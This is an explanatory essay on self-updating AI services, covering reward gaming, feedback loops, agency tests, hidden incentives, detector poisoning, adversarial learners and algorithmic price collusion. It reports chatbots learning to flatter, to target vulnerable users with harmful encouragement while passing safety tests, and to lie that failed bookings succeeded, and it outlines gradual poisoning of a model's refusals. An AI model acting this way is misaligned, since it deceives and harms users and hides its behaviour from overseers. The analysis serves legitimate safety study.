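For example, suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task. A genuine attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes the failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, other outputs must become more likely. These could include broken calls, even though they never receive a positive reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, they would then earn −1, less than the average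 for a genuine attempt.

The other case was Composer's habit, mentioned earlier, of asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the original reward never penalized them, no matter how rarely the model edited anything.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes a model more likely to game its reward but also makes the gaming easier to detect. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when they don't get working code, and their complaints help the company find the fault in the reward. This makes sense for broken tool calls, which are useless to everyone. It is much less convincing for flattery, because users can help correct a reward only if they notice the problem and dislike it, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the model that the company later withdrew.

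### Drift without a goal

A loop can drift or run away without any part of it having a goal. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid a penalty, which is a natural description, but the update rule can explain the result without any plan on the model's part. The website in the market example is even simpler. It only copies last week's average, the visitors only respond to the forecast, and nobody is trying to make the market grow forever.

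Examining the website's model alone would not reveal the problem, because the same rule is harmless when the response is 0.5 and makes the forecasts diverge when it is 1.2. The operator has to measure the response, which it could do by publishing a forecast of 10 for some markets and 20 for similar ones. If average attendance is 15 and 20, the response is (20 − 15)/(20 − 10) = 0.5, and the forecasts will stabilize with retraining. If the averages are 22 and 34, the response is 1.2, and the operator should stop retraining on the results. Such a comparison is much harder for a chatbot, whose answers can affect people in many ways at once, some of which take months to appear.

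## Whether learning from its own effects makes a service an agent

A system that itself ran experiments like the one with the market forecasts would learn sooner than one that waited for an operator to think of them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that this is true of learning in general. On this view, the best learners will choose their own data and actions, so competition will push developers towards building agents.

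The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then shows that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes, displays the best and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky suggested that far more capable AI could work the same way and would have no reason to trick anyone.

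Branwen's objection is partly economic. If a person has to approve every decision and this takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The more important argument is that a program can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from no to yes. With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1,000 to locate the point to within 0.001. If it can choose, it asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval and rules out half of it each time. Ten questions narrow the interval to 1/1,024, which is less than 0.001.

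The advantage is greater when success is rare. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips anything, so there is nothing to learn from a recording of its movements, but a robot that keeps varying its best attempt can improve. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but it needed to play against itself to become superhuman. Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions.

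The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and Branwen accepts that the extra flexibility can require more data and computation. Many of the essay's examples are choices inside a system, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. The program that searches for the midpoint chooses every example it learns from, but its choices don't move the midpoint. A route finder is different because drivers follow its directions and change the traffic. Branwen makes a good case that choosing data helps a system learn, but whether this makes the system an agent depends on how we define an agent.

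### Two tests of agency

The definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*. They illustrate it with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. If it aims right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

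0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it aims left. Now suppose that the ice changes and sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has had time to learn this will aim left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe will not change size if someone widens the pipe, so it is not an agent, however well it stops the water.

The same method can distinguish goals from means. The experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

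*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based on goals instead. The test follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may treat a system as having goals when this helps us predict its behaviour. It scores a system by how much better we can predict its behaviour, measured in log probability, if we assume it pursues a particular goal, perhaps imperfectly, than if we assume it acts at random.

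In the paper's example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see it and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking but fallible mouse predicts this with an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how strongly the cheese explains the mouse's movements, whether towards or away from it.

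This test doesn't require the system to adapt to anything. Its result depends heavily on which goals the tester considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score if the tester counts "produce exactly these outputs" as a goal. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore tell us little. The tester has to pick something the text affects, such as whether the user accepts a suggestion.

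### The model alone and the model with its update rule

A thermostat shows how the two tests can give different results. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat as an agent. But the goal of keeping the room at 20°C predicts the thermostat's normal behaviour very well, so the thermostat would score highly on the goal-based test.

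Cursor's Tab model is similar. Each version of Tab has fixed weights, so if programmers started rejecting a kind of suggestion they used to welcome, that version would keep offering it. Kenton and colleagues say that for this reason a trained policy in general is not an agent, but the training process is. Their distinction is close to the one Drexler draws between the product and the training system. Tab passes the test if its update rule is included, because later versions would learn to make fewer such suggestions. With or without the update rule, assuming that Tab's goal is to earn Cursor's reward may predict its behaviour well.

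The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. A new model may have a working update rule but still behave almost at random. It would adapt if its outputs had different effects, but no one could yet predict its behavior by assuming it has a goal.

| System | Would it adapt to different effects? | Does a goal predict its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes |
| One version of Tab | Generally no | Yes, if it has learned the reward well |
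| Tab with its update rule | Yes, over the next few updates | Yes, if it has learned the reward well |
| Untrained model with an update rule | Yes, given time | Not yet |

The second row is less clear for language models. If a user tells a frozen CodeBot that a command for copying files now deletes them, it will probably stop using the command. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether we treat each reply or the whole session as one decision. Similarly, whether a frozen CodeBot was still learning depended on the choice of basis.

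Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They use a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice before checking any of these properties. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C could count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, unless the observer has a rule that excludes trivial goals. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their method's answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.

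*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that researchers can measure how well a formal model fits a system, but cannot objectively measure the system's goal-directedness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depended on the chosen frame of reference, it would be a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system.

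The objection seems too strong for judging a service. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it is a fact once we choose the road as the frame. Whether the system adapts is likewise a fact once we decide whether to include the update rule. It makes sense to leave the rule out for a frozen release, because it won't run again while clients use that version. Clients of a self-updating service are using the rule as well as the model, so it is natural to test the two together.

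Self-updating services are often agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but so is the market website with its weekly retraining. If the response to its forecast weakened from 0.5 to 0.4, the forecast would settle at about 17 instead of 20, so the system acts differently when its actions have different effects.

This is a very weak kind of agency, because the website responds to the attendance figures without comparing what different forecasts would cause. It would also settle on a forecast of 20 if attendance averaged 20 for an unrelated reason, such as good weather. A client should be more concerned about steering, where a system favours outputs because of how they affect its future data.

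### Two forecasts that both come true

Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. An intern worries that once everyone relies on the machine, its predictions will shape events, and it may learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. Whether the intern is right depends on how the machine learns, as a variation on the market example shows.

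Suppose attendance averages 10 whenever the forecast is below 15, and 20 otherwise. The variance around the average is 1 for the small crowds and 4 for the large ones. Forecasts of 10 and 20 are both self-confirming, but the expected squared error is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

Plain refitting, the website's usual method, moves a forecast of 14 to 10 and a forecast of 16 to 20. It then keeps each forecast there, even though the errors at 20 are four times as large as those at 10. Both 10 and 20 are stable in the sense used in performative prediction, but only 10 is the best forecast.

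Now suppose the company runs two copies in separate towns, one forecasting 10 and the other 20, and software automatically replaces the copy with the larger total error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the software keeps the copy that forecasts 10 about 70% of the time when it compares them after one week, and about 98% of the time after ten weeks. A longer comparison more reliably favors the forecast that makes crowds easier to predict, even though neither copy contains a plan to keep crowds small.

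Both tests of agency distinguish selection from refitting. If we made the small crowds the erratic ones, selection would switch to the forecast of 20, while refitting would stay where it was. For the test based on goals, we can treat the forecast that ends up in use as the decision and low error as the goal. Refitting scores 0 if it is equally likely to start on either side of 15. Selection scores less than 0.1 after one week and about 0.6 after ten, close to the maximum of 0.69.

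### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A system could often improve its score by causing such a shift, but many training methods never lead it to do so. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause a shift hidden when the learner doesn't act on it, and revealed when the learner comes to act on it more often than chance would explain. They designed two very simple environments, called unit tests, to find out which training methods reveal the incentive.

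In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but eliminates the error on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A learner fails the test if it makes the inaccurate prediction to get easier data later.

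The second environment is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it is then giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

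Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The failures came when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Failures became common with large populations and short intervals, even though each learner was still trained on immediate results and the measure of performance hadn't changed.

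One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues found is the longer time scale of the outer loop, the process that selects or adjusts the learners. When they replaced population-based selection with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the learners again cooperated, but only if the algorithm maximised total reward over more than one step.

The other mechanism works even when selection uses only the reward from a single step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward. Selection can therefore favour cooperators.

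This can happen without an outer loop, as experiments with a simple method called Q-learning showed. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Because the learner tends to repeat its actions, its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from steps that followed cooperation. The learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had to choose the starting conditions carefully, because with ordinary ones the learner always defected. Training only on immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore its later effects, but these experiments are little evidence of how often a system will take them into account.

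Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If one learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer improves the first learner's relative score. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests and prevented it entirely with Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

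Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Greater accuracy alone might explain these larger effects, so the researchers compared systems at the same accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, systems with population-based training still caused more change.

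Context swapping didn't help with the simulated audiences. They became less alike as they responded to different recommendations, so a learner that moved between them kept serving audiences it wasn't suited to. Real audiences would probably diverge too, which makes the method hard to use where it would matter most.

Another proposal was to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past data, it may already reflect how people change after seeing certain recommendations, and the recommender would then still adapt to those changes. A service that keeps refitting its user model would keep having this problem.

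### Language models that learned to target users

In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version. The training data came from the model's own recent behaviour, as it would in a self-updating service.

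The four settings had about 128,000 different opening situations in total. In one, people tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, talked to a therapy chatbot. In the others, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised people unsure about trying something risky, or answered political questions.

When every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users' harmful plans in the therapy setting and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the booking setting, users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, and they couldn't see whether the booking tool had worked. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all.

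The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The background descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, but the chatbot could also learn to identify them from other distinguishing details.

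Targeting made the problem hard to detect. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were the same as the original's. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but didn't help much with the problem itself, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking.

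These results are evidence of steering in only some of the settings. The therapy chatbot exploited existing differences between users, whereas the advice chatbot changed what users did. In the simulation, users who took the risky action had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the action's drawbacks because of the higher ratings that came a turn later.

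The chatbot was still a fixed model between rounds of training. The goal of getting good ratings predicted its behaviour well, but if vulnerable users had started to rate encouragement poorly, the chatbot would have kept encouraging them until the next round. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it isn't enough to establish whether the chatbot intended to manipulate users.

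The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues say the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, and they cite a study from the same period in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew five months later suggests that real users' approval can have a similar effect. But that model flattered users in general, so we still don't know whether a live service would learn to single out the few who are vulnerable.

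### Conditions that encourage steering

Whether an update rule encourages steering depends partly on how far into the future its reward extends. Tab's reward ends with the user's next action, so training doesn't directly reward it for influencing what a programmer writes an hour later. Lyft's system accounts for effects hours ahead and steers drivers by design, but only through the trips it assigns. A chatbot with an equally long horizon would have many more ways to affect people. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and didn't see significantly more harm than with one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

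A short horizon is not enough if the learner gets credit for later effects in some other way. In the Q-learning runs, the reward covered only one step, but the learner's earlier actions had already shaped the situation in which it earned that reward. A service that sees the same people repeatedly can have the same problem. If earlier versions of CodeBot taught a programmer to accept suggestions without reading them, today's version earns high ratings partly for that reason. An operator could check for this by comparing ratings from long-standing users with ratings from similar new users.

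Automatic selection among versions of a service adds a second feedback loop, which can reward effects over a longer period than training does. Suppose every version of a chatbot trains only on the rating of its latest reply, but software keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month. Over time, this favours versions that make people dependent on them, even though no version was trained to do so. This effect is stronger if the versions differ more and the software compares them often. Choosing versions by their accuracy on a fixed set of test questions would avoid this particular incentive, because a chatbot can't make those questions easier.

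Finally, a system that influences its own inputs has more opportunities to learn that steering works. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study found their strategies through random variation in their replies, without needing to design experiments as Branwen's ideal learner would. Composer's clarifying questions also changed what the user would type next.

One way to limit this is to train a service only on data its own outputs haven't affected, such as code from programmers who don't use it, but on-policy methods like Tab's can't do that.

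## What learning against an opponent does to a service

Some of the people who supply a service with data want it to fail. A spammer sends test messages to find out what a filter lets through, and a competing shop watches how a pricing program reacts to its discounts. Both are adaptive opponents, whose next move depends on what the service did before. When a service learns in use, such opponents can work out how it learns and exploit this.

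### Regret and the Hedge algorithm

Researchers usually judge online learning by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a spam filter has two rules but can apply only one to each message, and every spam message gets past exactly one of them. The filter loses a point whenever a spam message gets through. If it loses 700 points over 1,000 messages and the better rule would have lost 400 by itself, the filter's regret is 300.

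A filter can learn by applying whichever of its two rules has lost less so far, a method called follow the leader. Because the method is deterministic, a spammer who knows it and the history can calculate which rule comes next and write a message that gets past it. Over 10,000 rounds, the filter loses all 10,000 points. The two rules' losses add up to 10,000, so the better rule would have lost at most 5,000, and the filter's regret is at least 5,000.

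The solution is to choose at random. In the Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, every choice starts with a weight of 1. After each round, Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate, and then picks its next choice with probability proportional to the weights. The spammer may know all the weights but can't predict the random draw. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and η is √(8 ln N / T) for N choices and T rounds, Hedge's expected regret is at most

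√((T ln N)/2).

For two choices and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.024 and the bound is about 59. The filter's expected loss is therefore at most about 5,059 points instead of 10,000. The bound grows only with the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero in longer games. Algorithms with this property are called no-regret learners.

### When the opponent reacts

Regret compares the learner's results with those a fixed choice would have had against the same moves by the opponent. This comparison is fair if the opponent settled on those moves in advance. But an adaptive opponent would have responded differently to different choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that ordinary regret can be misleading in that case.

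Suppose a pricing program chooses between a low and a high price in each of 10,000 rounds. Neither price loses points in the first round. But if the program opens with the low price, its rival starts a permanent price war, and the program loses 1 point in every later round, whatever it charges. It loses 9,999 points in total, yet its ordinary regret is zero because both prices do equally badly once the price war has begun. It would have lost nothing if it had charged the high price from the start.

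Arora and colleagues therefore proposed policy regret, which is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had from making the best fixed choice throughout, with the opponent reacting to that choice. Here the policy regret of opening low is 9,999. Hedge opens low half the time, so its expected policy regret is about 5,000.

No algorithm can avoid this problem against every opponent. If a learner makes some opening move with probability p, an opponent can punish that move forever, and the learner's expected policy regret over T rounds is then about pT. Experimenting doesn't help, because the learner can't undo its first move.

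A learner can even reduce its ordinary regret by making its alternatives look bad. If a move always provokes the opponent into imposing high losses on every option, the learner can repeat it with almost no further regret. An operator who monitored only regret would think the service was learning well. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive opponent.

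The outlook is better if the opponent has a short memory. Suppose it reacts only to the learner's last m choices. The learner can then stick with each choice for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, and update once on the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent is responding only to the current choice, so the learner finds out what that choice costs in the long run. Arora and colleagues proved that the policy regret is at most

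τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over J rounds. They applied this to EXP3, an algorithm similar to Hedge that sees only the loss of the choice it made, as many services do. For k choices, its R(J) is √(7Jk ln k). With two choices, an opponent who remembers one round and batches of 16, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 1,890, or 19% of the rounds. Over a million rounds, with batches of 74, it is about 40,400, or 4%.

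A service that faces opponents may do better if it updates less often, in batches, because when it updates after every round, the opponent's reaction to an old choice can look like the effect of the new one. Batches don't solve the problem if the opponent is a company or person who remembers for longer than any practical batch.

### Exploiting a known learning rule

Some opponents want to profit from the learner, and they can sometimes do so without making it lose. Deng, Schneider and Sivan asked how much such an opponent can gain by knowing how the learner learns in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019). In their main example, the opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. In this version, with one number filled in, each cell lists the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

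| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent earns money only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. It couldn't profit if it had to announce how often it would play each row. If it played Bottom more than half the time, the learner would do better with Mid, and if it played Bottom half the time or less, its losses from Top would cancel its gains. The most an opponent can earn by announcing its strategy first is called the Stackelberg value, which is 0 here.

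Suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 5,000 rounds. By then, Left would have earned 500, Right 0 and Mid −5,000, so the learner is playing Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left's total falls by 1 a round, and after about 500 rounds the learner moves to Right. Mid would now be a better reply, but its total started this phase at −5,000 and reaches zero only in the last round. The opponent earns 2 points a round for about 4,500 rounds, or 9,000 in total.

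The learner finishes with about 0 points. No single column would have earned more, so the learner has almost no regret, even though the opponent gained a lot by exploiting the learner's out-of-date record of Mid.

Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely picks a choice whose total payoff so far is clearly behind another's. Mean-based learners include EXP3 and the multiplicative weights method, of which Hedge is a version. The opponent needs to know only that the learner is mean-based, not its exact algorithm or its random draws.

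An opponent can't do much better than the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two choices, or if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. The contest between a spammer and a filter is close to the second case, but pricing is not, because two firms can both gain at their customers' expense.

Keeping swap regret low also protects the learner. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned by consistently replacing some of its choices with others. In the example, it would have earned about 4,500 more points by playing Mid every time it played Right, so its swap regret is large even though its ordinary regret is about zero. A standard construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. A developer can therefore prevent this kind of exploitation by changing the update rule, without giving the service any new powers.

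Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the opponent's best plan. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) have since shown that this can be computationally hard. This hardness does little to protect a service in practice, because an opponent needs only a profitable plan, not the best one, and the plan in the example is a single switch.

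### Poisoning a detector

In a poisoning attack, someone sends a service data designed to change what it learns. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much data this takes for a simple detector of attacks on computer systems. The detector represents each web request as a point and calculates the mean of the normal points. It accepts a new point within a fixed distance of the mean, called the acceptance radius, and raises an alarm otherwise. Every accepted point then changes the mean. The attacker knows the detector's state and can add data, but can't alter or delete any.

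The best attack places each point at the edge of the acceptance region, in the direction of the malicious request the attacker eventually wants to send. The detector accepts the point, the mean moves slightly, and the next point can go slightly further. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker wants to move the mean by three radii, far enough for the detector to accept a request four radii from the original mean.

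If the detector keeps all its data, each attack point has less influence than the one before. Moving the mean of n points by D radii then takes about

n(e^D − 1) = 1,000 × (e³ − 1) ≈ 19,000

attack points. If every new point instead has a fixed weight of 1/1,000, it moves the mean by a thousandth of a radius, so the attacker needs only

nD = 1,000 × 3 = 3,000.

For six radii, the numbers are about 402,000 and 6,000.

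Keeping every data point makes the detector hard to poison but slow to follow real changes in web traffic, which is the stability-plasticity tradeoff again. After the 19,000 points of the three-radii attack, a new legitimate point would have a weight of only about 1/20,000. Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that keeps its stored data more varied by replacing the stored point nearest to each new one. In their simulations, the attacker's progress was still proportional to the number of attack points, and with high-dimensional data it was faster than against the fixed-weight detector.

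Limiting the attacker's share of the data works much better. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the points that the fixed-weight detector learns from, the expected shift can't exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts, because honest data keep pulling the mean back. At 5% the limit is about 0.05 radii, and to shift the mean by three radii the attacker would have to supply 75% of the data. The operator can also watch for false alarms, since the detector starts to reject honest requests as its mean moves away from them. In Kloft and Laskov's model, if false alarms exceed a set rate, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning.

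These limits assume that honest traffic stays centred where it began, in which case the detector has little need to keep learning. If honest traffic also drifts, the operator has to distinguish the drift from an attack. An attacker who can open thousands of accounts may be able to supply a large share of the data.

Language models are harder to analyse because they have no single mean to defend. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a series of seemingly harmless requests for chemistry tutoring, which gradually change what the model refuses to do. The attacker's share of the data matters here too. One user normally supplies a tiny fraction of the data when all users share the same weights. If the service keeps separate weights for each user, the attacker supplies all the data for one copy, so there is no data from honest users to offset the attack, but the damage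 is confined to that copy.

### Algorithms that learn to set prices

Pricing is the best-studied test of whether simple learners become strategic when they adapt to each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two firms each used a Q-learning algorithm to set prices. The algorithms had no prior information about the market, couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate.

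Each algorithm kept a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run profit it expected from charging price a in state s. The state was the pair of prices that the firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 states and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the algorithm updated the estimate it had just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, ·)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, α is the learning rate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95. The algorithms set prices at random at first and experimented less and less over time.

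Each firm's cost was 1 per unit. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). The average was between 70 and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. It was 85% across 1,000 runs of the setting they studied most closely. With three firms it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

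High prices alone don't prove that the algorithms were strategic, since they might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Economists usually reserve the word collusion for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested for punishment by stopping the learning and forcing one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the long-run profit of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4%.

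The algorithms also behaved more competitively when punishment couldn't work. When δ was 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16%. It was also small when the algorithms had no memory of past prices. These tests are strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish.

With middling settings, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

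### Do the algorithms punish price cuts?

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and came to a different conclusion. They saw the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one algorithm to raise its price instead, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. That response is hard to explain as punishment, because the price rise helped the rival.

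They traced this to the shape of the learned strategies. Two frozen strategies and a pair of starting prices determine all later prices, so the prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final prices or the same cycle. Prices in those pairs would therefore return to their old pattern after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated.

Calvano and colleagues had considered this explanation. They pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again, which seemed unlikely if the system were just drifting back to its resting point. But prices can drift back indirectly, so the further cuts don't settle the question.

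Other tests gave the algorithms a new opponent and showed that they had mostly learned to deal with one particular partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each algorithm with a program that charged a high price until someone undercut it, and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut it. The researchers also matched frozen algorithms from separate training runs, and the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had tried something similar with learning still switched on, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering over tens of thousands of periods.

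Finally, the audit calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen partner, and these plans raised profits by 17.5% on average. The algorithms had kept prices high because they had never tried the deviations that would have been more profitable. The size of the gain contradicts Calvano and colleagues' view that even a clever opponent could gain very little from fully trained algorithms. They had found that neither side could gain by changing its strategy in about half of their sessions, but this was true of only one pair in the audit. The length of training explains part of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs for as long as the original study required, the average gain fell to 10.4%, which is still substantial, though five pairs is a small sample.

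*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains how prices can stay high without punishment. If an algorithm stops trying a lower price, it never corrects its estimate of what that price would earn. Regulators who look only for punishment could therefore miss a market where prices are too high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the common view that high prices without threats must come from poor optimisation.

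More capable algorithms may really learn to punish. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied soft actor-critic algorithms, which can choose any price instead of picking from a list. When the algorithms reached high prices, they generally sustained them with rewards and punishments. Where they did not punish, the profit from undercutting was typically only a few hundredths of a percent. It would therefore be a mistake to extend the audit's conclusion about simple Q-learning to every pricing algorithm.

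A more capable learner can also exploit a weaker one instead of colluding with it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster version of Q-learning, based on a neural network, exploited the ordinary version.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Learning to Charge More* cites a study of petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only where a station had local competitors. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since better predictions of demand should have helped isolated stations too. But the result doesn't show whether the software learned to punish rivals, or even whether it learned from experience.

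### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without hundreds of thousands of periods of training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in a market like Calvano and colleagues' and told them in ordinary language to maximise long-term profit. The models could see past prices and their own sales, but they had no description of demand and could communicate only through prices. The instructions didn't suggest cooperation or retaliation, and the models weren't told that their competitor was a computer. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

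Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected profits. One set repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. A company could therefore make its pricing less competitive without intending to, and a regulator might see nothing suspicious in its instructions.

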